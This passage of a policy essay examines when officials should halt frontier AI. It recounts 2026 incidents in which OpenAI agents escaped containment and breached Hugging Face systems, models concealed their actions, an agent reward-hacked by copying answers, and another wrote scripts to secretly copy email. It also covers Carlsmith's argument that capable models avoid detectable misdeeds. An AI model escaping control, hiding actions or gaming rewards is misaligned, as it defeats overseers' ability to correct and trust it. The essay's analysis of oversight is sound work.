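| Staff see three such events within 60 days | 5 July | Several groups at OpenAI |
| Agents enter another company's live systems | 11 July, but traceable to OpenAI only from 20 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI, each with half |
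| The developer discloses an attack | 21 July | The public |
| Outside investigators report | 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, then the public |
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Not reached on any published account | Nobody |

The early triggers would have given the most warning, but only OpenAI could have acted on them. A halt in late May would have come more than six weeks before the attack, yet no official knew there was anything to halt until the attack was over.

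Even a low harm threshold, such as any intrusion into another company's live systems, would have been hard to apply. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, while OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them with the attack. For about nine days, nobody could have said whose models to stop. OpenAI's reconstruction also shows agents using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as 13 May, but this could not have triggered a halt because nobody had noticed it.

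The pattern trigger does best in the table because it would have fired six days before the attack and two days before OpenAI restarted the evaluations. But a good rule is easy to choose once the dates are known. A rule requiring two events would have fired on 27 June, and one requiring four might not have fired in time. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts led to nothing serious.

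Counting every small event would also cause many halts. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or projects in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, and they found no resulting harm. Under a three-event rule, these tests alone would still have triggered a halt.

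Smaller incidents should probably trigger smaller responses. What the team saw in May was a good reason to stop the affected runs and check whether others had the same weakness, but not to halt frontier development across the industry.

### How often incidents lead to a stop

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of what happens when no trigger is in place. He used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by a nonprofit. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop his classification rules, he had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. Each model judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

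Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, about 80%. Institutions stopped it in 209 of the other 241, when companies withdrew products, regulators or courts issued orders, or platforms cut off access. Automatic cut-offs inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't, much like OpenAI's staff on 27 June. In the other 632, the authority or the technology for a stop was missing. Of these, 35 involved agents and other highly autonomous systems, and 30 of those lacked the technology, so a trigger aimed at agents may lead to a halt order that nobody has the technical means to carry out.

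The 80% figure depends heavily on Perez's decision not to count a withdrawal after the harm was complete. When a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and the mall docked its robots within days, he recorded no stop. But he counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. An incident trigger is meant to prevent the next harm, so the robot case arguably shows a trigger working.

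Using language models to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. In about 80% of the retained incidents, Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most incidents fall into the "no stop" category. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first judgement and 0.32 for the second. Perez resolved the disagreements by rules he had registered beforehand, though he had already seen a preview of 200 cases.

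Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases they had agreed on and changed five. He warns that this rate does not apply to the whole set. The models were least consistent in judging how autonomous a system was and what kind of harm it did, which weakens the finding about agents.

Nobody could use the database to run a near-miss trigger, because it doesn't label the near misses it includes. It is also unlikely to include a stop that quietly prevented harm.

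### Why a quiet year proves little

Using incidents as a trigger relies on more dangerous systems causing more incidents. Carlsmith argues that a capable system may avoid only the misdeeds people would catch, which is a reason to expect more dangerous systems to cause fewer incidents.

If a weak model has goals that its developers would oppose, it misjudges what it can get away with, and people catch it. A more capable model with such goals takes only the actions that people would miss or could not reverse, so visible incidents may become rarer as the danger grows. Correcting a model whenever it is caught could make this worse if the model learns to avoid detection but keeps its goals.

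A year without incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would be careful enough to avoid them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would get through a year without an incident 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would be careless and get through the year only 20% of the time, a quiet year lowers the chance of danger to about 18%. If it would be careful and get through 80% of the time, the chance drops only to about 47%.

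Carlsmith's argument applies only to a model that can predict detection and is willing to wait. A model that cheats to pass its current test has less reason to wait. Companies also run many copies of a model, so one copy's misjudgement may expose it, and monitoring could improve as fast as hiding does. The argument therefore makes a period without incidents weaker evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that such a period is a sign of danger.

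### What the incidents of 2026 add

So far incidents have become more frequent. In a database that ran to May 2026, Perez found only two cases of a system resisting an attempt to stop it. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reported the intrusions described earlier. On 4 August the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos had used fake accounts to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide what it had done. The next day Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of concerning behaviour.

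In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outsider. He estimates that the true number is above 80, though his firm sells protection against such events.

These incidents count against a simple version of Carlsmith's argument, in which today's best models would already be too careful to be caught. They also show that a lack of reported incidents can be misleading. In May, someone relying on the public database would have thought that agents very rarely escaped, even though OpenAI's agents were already doing so. Part of the later increase in reported cases came from searching old records, which is how Anthropic found its cases.

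Several of the models tried to hide what they had done. Only the failed attempts are known, so nobody can count how many succeeded. Training may even encourage concealment, because rewarding undetected cheating favours models that cheat without being caught. One OpenAI agent exploited a vulnerability to copy the answer to its task and was rewarded for succeeding, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The evidence from 2026 is consistent with that fear but can't confirm it.

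The incidents were also surprisingly easy to dismiss. OpenAI called the breach a warning shot "for the world", according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that such talk is a sales pitch from companies with an interest in hyping their systems.

People who take the breach seriously can still draw different lessons from it. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the default reading as neglect of basic cybersecurity, but the panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Poor security would justify halting the tests until the sandbox is repaired, but a halt limited to testing would not fix a problem caused by the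 training methods.

### Reports, deadlines and someone to add them up

An outside authority can't act on an incident it never hears about, so an incident trigger needs a duty to report. That duty has to cover internal tests and near misses, because every warning before 11 July came from inside OpenAI's research environment. The October guidance recommends that developers share incidents and near misses with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* states that this sharing is voluntary.

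OpenAI voluntarily discloses some near misses. On 18 November it described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. This event would not meet any harm threshold, but it would matter a great deal if three other companies had seen the same thing.

If a near-miss report could itself halt a company's work, the company would have a reason not to look for near misses. A sensible rule would therefore penalize companies heavily for hiding near misses and little or not at all for reporting them.

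The deadline for reporting an incident matters as much as the duty to report it. If the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit had applied to OpenAI's tests, a report on the May sightings would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was under way, and a report on the 5 July discovery would have been due on 20 July. Under a three-day limit, all three reports would have been due by 8 July.

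A deadline of this kind doesn't help when the company finds out late. The Mitiga executive notes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. He adds that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Developers would also need a duty to search their records regularly, as Anthropic did in a single search after July.

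Finally, somebody has to put the reports together. At OpenAI, different people handled the signals of May, June and July. The company has since begun to centralise its incident response, but that doesn't bring together reports from different companies. The UN panel observes in its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Agents from OpenAI and Google both crossed their limits in May, and a body that received prompt reports from both companies could have asked in June whether the two cases had a common cause.

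Public trackers can't do the job of adding up incident reports, because they depend on what companies publish. The OECD incident monitor's entry for the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the breach. The body that adds up the reports needs to receive them in confidence and in a common format. It also needs the right to ask for the underlying logs and a direct line to whoever can order the halt.

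## How strong must the evidence be before a halt is ordered?

An official who receives an incident report or a failed test result will seldom know whether the danger is real. Waiting for certainty would often mean acting too late, but acting on every suspicion would keep frontier AI stopped almost permanently. The action threshold, which is the probability of real danger above which a halt does more good than harm, can be well below 50%.

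### The action threshold

Let C be the cost of a needless halt. Let B be the net benefit of a warranted halt, which is the harm it prevents minus the cost of halting. If p is the probability that the danger is real, an official who orders a halt can expect to gain p × B and lose (1 − p) × C. The halt does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If B is 99 times C, it is 1%. Both ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured B or C for a halt on frontier AI. Requiring the danger to be more likely than not, the usual standard in a civil lawsuit, would be appropriate only if B and C were equal.

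Weather researchers use the same rule. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company deciding each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting before a freeze therefore saved a net $4,000, and the formula gives a threshold of 1,000/(1,000 + 4,000), or 20%. A manager who salted only when a freeze was more likely than not would have lost a lot of money.

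C and B depend on the particular order. Withdrawing one model costs far less than a national moratorium, so weaker evidence can justify it, provided that the withdrawal would deal with the danger.

### Why most alarms can be false and still worth acting on

The chance that an alarm is correct depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of models that are dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

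If 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 safe models, then only 18 of the 116 flagged models are dangerous. A flagged model therefore has about a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, even though the test flags 90% of dangerous models.

At 15.5%, a halt is justified under either the 10% or the 1% threshold. If officials halted every model that failed, more than five in six of the halts could prove needless, and the policy would still have been right. The US National Weather Service already works with a similar rate of false alarms, about 75% for tornado warnings, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019).

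An official with a 10% threshold would let an untested model run, since its chance of being dangerous is 2%, and would use the test to identify dangerous ones. An official with a 1% threshold should halt the untested model until it passes the test, which would lower its chance of being dangerous to about 0.2%. Altman and Brockman's proposal that developers should have to prove their safeguards adequate makes most sense at a threshold this low.

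The result also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of models were dangerous, an alarm would raise the chance that a model is dangerous to about 8%, and the official with the 10% threshold should not order a halt.

### Moving the cut-off

A test that gives a score needs a cut-off, and moving it to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. LeClerc's experiment shows this with real weather forecasts. He gave the students a computer aid that recommended salting the roads whenever the chance of freezing reached a set level, and he varied that level between groups. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

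| The aid advises salting at | Nights salted | Salted needlessly | Freezing nights missed | Cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest cut-off is 20%, which matches the formula. Setting it ten points too low costs $1,000 more, while setting it ten points too high costs $5,000 more. Someone who is unsure of the right cut-off but thinks missed alarms cost more than false alarms has some reason to err on the low side.

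The best cut-off for an AI test likewise depends on the stakes. Suppose the evaluators could raise the cut-off so that the test flagged only 12 of the 20 dangerous models but also only 20 of the safe ones. Let B be the harm from each missed danger and C the harm from each needless halt. If B is nine times C, the change would reduce the total harm from 116C to 92C, but if B is 99 times C, it would increase the total from 296C to 812C.

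The earlier result, that an official with a 10% threshold should halt every model that fails the sensitive version, applies only when the official doesn't know the scores. Models that fail can have very different scores. Of those that only the sensitive version flags, six are dangerous and 78 are safe, a 7% chance of danger, so an official who sees the scores should let them run. Officials therefore need companies to report scores, because they make worse decisions when told only "pass" or "fail".

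### One alarm or several?

Most officials would have more than one indicator, such as a test of cyber skill and a test for deception. A rule can require a halt if any indicator is triggered or only if all of them are. The table below applies both rules to two tests, each as accurate as the one above, and assumes their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models halted, of 20 | Safe models halted, of 980 | Chance that a halted model is dangerous |
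|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Halt if any test fires | 19.8 | 186 | 9.6% |
| Halt if all tests fire | 16.2 | 10 | 62% |

Ordering a halt when any indicator signals danger misses almost no dangerous models but nearly doubles the number of needless halts. If all the indicators must signal danger, there are almost no needless halts, but nearly twice as many dangerous models are missed. These effects grow with the number of indicators. With ten such indicators, the "any" rule would halt about 65% of safe models, and the "all" rule would catch only about 35% of dangerous ones. The same arithmetic applies when several people must agree to a halt.

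When one test fires and the other doesn't, the two results cancel out, and the chance of danger returns to 2%. The "any" rule treats this split result as an alarm, so the chance of danger after an alarm drops below 10% under that rule. Considering how many indicators fired and how reliable each one is uses more of the information than either rule does.

The assumption that test results are independent is doubtful. If a model recognises tests, passing a second one adds little evidence that it is safe. Two tests that share a faulty scoring method may also both fail a safe model, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm that the model is dangerous. Evidence of different kinds, such as a test result and an incident report, is less likely to share a weakness, so agreement between them should count for more.

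### Do false alarms destroy trust?

So far C has covered only the direct cost of a needless halt. If most alarms are false, people may also stop responding to them. Researchers have looked for this "cry wolf effect" for decades, with mixed results.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early laboratory work, published as *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He told participants that they would receive a strong electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. Their heart rate and skin conductivity suggested that a new threat frightened them less after a cancellation. But people can be less afraid and still take precautions. In later experiments, Breznitz also gave participants a way to protect themselves, and they received three successive warnings and had three minutes to act.

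In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students a task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. In the AI example, officials who did this would act on only 15.5% of the alarms, picked more or less at random, and would let about 15 of the 18 flagged dangerous models run. If each alarm puts the chance of danger above the threshold, they should act on every one.

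The salting experiment, also reported in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), is harder to interpret. Among the 354 students analysed, those whose aid had the highest share of false alarms (68%) followed its advice less closely than those whose aid had 64%. The researchers called the effect moderate in size and, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), said this was the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment for a significant cry wolf effect in weather decisions.

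Yet Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against the effect. The results give some support to both readings. Raising the aid's cut-off from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms to 60% but did not significantly improve trust, compliance or decisions. The 40% cut-off produced the fewest false alarms, but the advice then had no measurable influence on what students did. LeClerc suspects that the missed freezes had begun to do harm. The experiment suggests that too many false alarms hurt compliance, but that avoiding them by missing real dangers does not restore it.

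Evidence from real disasters is equally divided. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The regression can't show that the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

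In four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, Lim and colleagues found that the actual share of tornado warnings that were false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they took protective action. Residents had little idea of that share, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter. Besides relying on self-reports, the surveys could easily have missed a modest effect because false alarm rates varied little between counties. On average, about 87% of warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where all of them had been.

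Lim and colleagues review an earlier survey of 804 people, which found that a county's false alarms predicted behaviour. Another study they cite found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms damaged trust in the National Weather Service. Repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence does not support the fear that a few will destroy a warning system.

### What carries over to a few officials

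Residents and students are poor stand-ins for the handful of people who would order a halt. Air traffic controllers are probably the closest comparison. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 automatic alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. About 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often begun to act before the alert sounded.

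Expertise alone may not explain this, because the controllers could also watch the aircraft on radar and judge each alert for themselves. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that student pilots who had to fly while monitoring a cockpit alert did comply less as it became more prone to false alarms. An official who can read the logs and scores behind an alarm can judge it much as the controllers could, while one who receives only a company's verdict is closer to the students in Bliss's experiment.

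A halt also differs from a warning because a company can't lawfully ignore it, so distrust would lead instead to lawsuits, employees who stop reporting problems, or foreign governments that refuse to join the next halt. Nobody has studied alarms as rare and expensive as these. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, says people respond differently to one false alarm than to repeated ones, which is somewhat reassuring because halts should be rare. But a justified halt may look like a false alarm for years, and officials could lose trust as a result.

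Explaining a false alarm may limit the damage. Mackie concludes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond as readily to the next warning. Breznitz found that a later explanation did not restore the credibility of his threats, but his participants had no other reason to trust him, so research on real hazards is probably the better guide. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic set a poor example by giving no explanation.

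Stating the probability also helps. In LeClerc's experiment, students who saw the chance of freezing beside the aid's advice followed the advice more closely and made better decisions, and this worked better than raising the cut-off. But stating the probability can lead people to underreact to serious, unlikely dangers. In his earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%, yet students who saw a chance of between 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. An official who is told the probability of danger is 15% might make the same mistake. LeClerc suggests expressing such risks in relative terms, although he warns that this can make people too cautious. In the AI example, danger is nearly eight times as likely after an alarm as before it. A report that gave this figure together with the 15.5% probability and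 the action threshold would be harder to misread.

The formula can account for lost trust. Suppose that another warranted alarm will come, and that a needless halt now adds five percentage points to the chance that officials ignore it. The loss from a needless halt is then C plus 5% of B. If B is nine times C, the threshold for action rises from 10% to about 14%. If B is 99 times C, it rises from 1% to almost 6%. An alarm that indicates a 15.5% chance of danger still justifies a halt in both cases. But if a needless halt added ten points instead of five, the threshold in the first case would rise above 17%, and the same alarm would no longer justify a halt. The size of this cry wolf effect can therefore change the decision, and nobody has measured it for officials like these.

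### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that nobody knows the probability of an event that has never happened. The National Weather Service can count thousands of tornadoes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Two officials who read the same alarm may therefore reach very different conclusions. If one initially thinks 0.1% of models are dangerous and the other thinks 10%, the alarm from the example would raise their estimates of the chance that this model is dangerous to about 0.9% and 50%, respectively.

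An official who dismisses the calculation still has to decide, and leaving the model running assumes that the probability of danger is below the threshold. The initial estimate of that probability also doesn't need to be precise. With the test in the example, anyone whose initial estimate is above about 1.2% should order a halt after an alarm if the threshold is 10%, and anyone above about 0.11% should do so if it is 1%. People whose estimates differ tenfold may therefore agree on whether to order a halt. This argument is weakened, however, by its assumption that the test's accuracy is known. To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, evaluators would need a set of models already proved dangerous, and they don't have one.

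Critics can also argue that halts have hidden harms, such as the loss of the defensive tool that security teams were using until June, or the sudden leap that Alaga and Schuett feared at the end of a pause. If a needless halt does ten times as much harm as estimated, a 10% threshold should have been about 53%, and a 1% threshold about 9%. An alarm at 15.5% would then justify a halt only if the original threshold was 1%.

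B may be wrong too, because a halt doesn't always prevent the harm. Suppose a disaster would do 100 times as much damage as a halt. If the halt is certain to prevent it, B is 99 times C and the threshold is 1%. If the halt has only a one-in-five chance of working, because other companies carry on or someone has already copied the model, the threshold is 5%. If it has less than a one-in-a-hundred chance, no evidence could justify it, since even if the danger were certain, the halt would do more damage than it was expected to prevent. The likelihood that a halt will work deserves as much scrutiny as the danger, and was largely what the argument over the June withdrawal was about.

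The formula also appears to justify too much. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake might put B at a million times C, which gives a threshold of about one in a million. Hardly any model could be shown to be that safe, so a halt would be justified almost regardless of the evidence. Opponents can make C enormous too, by claiming that a halt might let a dictatorship take over the world or delay cures for millions of people.

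We can answer some of this within the formula. If a needless halt makes officials five percentage points more likely to ignore a later warranted alarm, the action threshold never falls below about 4.8%, however large B becomes, because higher stakes also make ignoring that alarm more harmful. This floor depends on an invented figure and on there being a later warranted alarm, but it shows why enormous stakes don't make every halt worthwhile. Anyone who would halt on a one-in-a-million chance is also in effect proposing a permanent halt. That would mean losing frontier AI altogether, which is a much larger loss than one pause. A permanent halt may still be the right policy, as MIRI believes, but its supporters should defend it openly as a moratorium and not as a response to an alarm.

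### Shorter and smaller halts

Officials can also reduce C by ordering less than a full halt. Suppose that B is nine times C for a full halt, and that a limited step, such as pausing the riskiest training runs, costs a twentieth as much and brings a third of the benefit. The limited step is worthwhile once the probability reaches about 1.6%. Moving from there to a full halt is worthwhile only above about 14%, rather than 10%, because the limited step has already secured part of the benefit. Halting in stages thus allows officials to act earlier on weak evidence and to require stronger evidence for a full halt.

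A short halt also allows time for another test. If each of the 116 models that failed the first test is paused for two weeks and given a second, independent test of the same quality, the second test flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and 10 of the 98 safe ones. Long halts on safe models fall from 98 to 10, but nearly two more dangerous models are released. This trade is worthwhile if B is nine times C and the pauses do little harm. It is not worthwhile if B is 99 times C, because a model that fails one test and passes the other still has a 2% chance of being dangerous. An official with a 1% threshold would have to keep the halt in place until a more convincing test cleared the model.

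OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 suggest that rich companies, at least, can afford short halts. But a limited halt helps only if it covers the source of the danger. A pause in training, for example, has almost no benefit if the dangerous model is already finished.

Short halts may also be extended. If the retest is inconclusive, an official who ordered two weeks will be under pressure to order two more, and the disruption will approach that of a long halt. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on a provisional order would at least make the official find new grounds before continuing. Officials would probably also order halts more often if each one were less disruptive, which means more false alarms. It is unknown whether ten brief false alarms damage trust more than a single long one, because the cry wolf studies varied how often alarms were false but not how much disruption each one caused.

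## Why might everyone see the warning signs and still not act?

Companies and officials watch one another, and each may hold back because nobody else seems worried. Similarly, the riders at Davis station walked past a trapped man and did not press a button, though any of them could have. The action threshold, by contrast, describes one official who weighs the evidence and then decides.

### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

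Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the best-known account of this problem in 2017 in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He thinks the main purpose of a fire alarm is to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the alarm, knows that the others know, and so on. People can then walk out without looking foolish. The alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and Yudkowsky could not recall a single alarm in his life that had turned out to mean a real fire.

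Yudkowsky relies on an experiment in Latane and Darley's (1968) *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. 75% of those who sat alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each member of a group had behaved like the students who were alone, at least one of the three would have reported it about 98% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking the others, saw calm faces and stayed put.

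He then argues that progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of human mental work, will never produce an alarm of its own. Even the people closest to an invention misjudge how near it is, and people further from the work know even less. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

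The signs are also open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Sceptics can explain away any later achievement the same way. Leading scientists had said they would be convinced AGI was close by signs such as seeing how to build it with their current tools. Yudkowsky points out that they would see this only when AGI was nearly finished.

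He offers readers a way to check their own motives. Suppose you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. If acting would feel much easier if everyone else gave the same estimate and thought it right to act on it, your doubts were about other people rather than AI.

Yudkowsky wanted people to start safety research early and did not discuss halts. The lack of a shared signal should be a bigger obstacle to a halt than to such research, because a researcher can start alone, whereas a company that halts alone may achieve little.

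### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, answered him in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agrees that people often fail to act on a risk when others are watching, but disputes what the experiment shows. The smoke was harmless, so the groups that ignored it were right. Three people's impressions may also be better evidence than one person's, in which case the lone students could have overreacted.

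Embarrassment may not be the cause either. Students who stayed in the room said they had decided the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In a companion study, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard an epileptic seizure. Those who believed others were also listening were slower to report it, although the other listeners couldn't see them. The researchers attributed the delay to each person feeling less responsible. Grace adds that many acts unconnected with fear feel just as hard in company, such as correcting a professor's equation or wearing a cape.

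The remedy depends on why people don't act. If they fear looking foolish, a public signal should help. If they assume somebody else will deal with the problem, they need a named person whose job is to deal with it.

Grace also doubts that real alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. (The professor involved told her that the experiment was genuine but that his team never wrote it up, so this is little more than an anecdote.) In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when someone in a vest told them to go. A fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace guesses that alarms help mostly by alerting people who haven't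 noticed a fire, and that when people do file out together, they do so largely because an authority expects it.

She argues that groups usually reach a decision without any alarm going off. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, a second person agrees, and a third goes to look. Countries began banning the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which followed years of concern among smaller groups. She concedes that this process isn't obviously up to the challenge of AI, and suspects that people will coordinate too late.

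Yudkowsky's prediction that the warning signs would stay open to dispute has held up well. METR could not produce one robust score for GPT-5.6 Sol, and after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a computer scientist still dismissed talk of a warning shot as a sales pitch. His prediction that opinion would barely move until the end has held up less well. In 2026 concern spread in steps, much as Grace expected, and the heads of AI companies talked openly about slowing down.

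Yudkowsky's conclusion that there can be no alarm short of a running AGI doesn't follow from the rest of his argument. Grace points out that people build fire alarms, choosing how much smoke should set one off and teaching everyone else to leave when it rings. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that no discovery in AI will serve as an alarm on its own, but those reasons don't rule out an institution creating one.

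### What common knowledge adds

A standard puzzle in computer science, the coordinated attack problem, shows why it isn't enough for everyone to know the same fact. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a town. They will win if both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone will be destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

The first general sends word to attack at dawn but won't move until he knows the message arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. The second general won't move until he knows his confirmation arrived, so he needs a reply. No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan did work, and take the version that needs the fewest messages. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it didn't, or the sender might attack alone. So the last message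 was unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest. Real generals could, for instance, send a hundred messengers at once and accept the small risk that none gets through. Companies can accept a small risk too, but only if the risk of acting alone is small enough for them to bear.

Suppose that three AI companies have each found strong private evidence of danger, and that each is willing to halt only if the others will. If all three halt, each gains 4 compared with carrying on, because the danger recedes. A company that halts while even one rival carries on loses 6, since it gives up business and the danger remains. A company that carries on gains and loses nothing. The numbers are invented. If q is the probability that both rivals will halt, halting is worthwhile when

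4q > 6(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 60%.

Each of the three companies thinks there is a 70% chance that each rival has found the same evidence, independently of the other. A rival without the evidence will carry on. Even if a rival with the evidence were certain to halt, the chance that both rivals would halt is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Each company therefore carries on, although all three have evidence that would justify a joint halt.

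Now suppose that employees gossip, and each company privately learns that both rivals have the evidence too. All three now know all the facts about the danger. But a rival that hasn't heard the gossip will reason as before and carry on, so each company has to guess whether the others have heard. If it puts that chance at 70% for each rival, the chance that both have heard is again 49%, and all three carry on. With five companies, the chance that all four rivals have heard drops to 24%. If more private gossip tells each company that its rivals have heard, it still has to guess whether they know that about each other.

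A public signal removes the guessing. Suppose an auditor tests all three companies, then reads out the results with all of them in the room.

| What the companies know | Chance, as each sees it, that both rivals halt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own evidence | At most 49% | All carry on |
| Each has privately learned of the others' evidence | At most 49% | All carry on |
| All hear the results together | Depends on what each expects of the others | All may halt, or all may carry on |
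| All hear the results together, having agreed what they would do | Close to 100% if they trust the agreement | All halt |

The announcement makes a joint halt possible, but a company that expects its rivals to continue will continue too. An earlier agreement about what the announcement means makes a joint halt likely.

The example also assumes that every company prefers a joint halt to carrying on alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a worse situation, a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does better by carrying on even when its rivals stop. If a company gained 7 from carrying on alone and 4 from a joint halt, no announcement would persuade it to stop, but a penalty of more than 3 would. Outsiders can't easily tell which situation the companies are in, because a company that secretly planned to carry on would also have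 reason to say it would stop if the others did.

### What happened after the companies' employees spoke up

Employees of AI companies have used open letters to create common knowledge. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter opposing pressure on their employers over military AI. They wrote that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

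A larger attempt came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" warned that automated AI research might move faster than people could understand or control. It described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, according to the text thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development.

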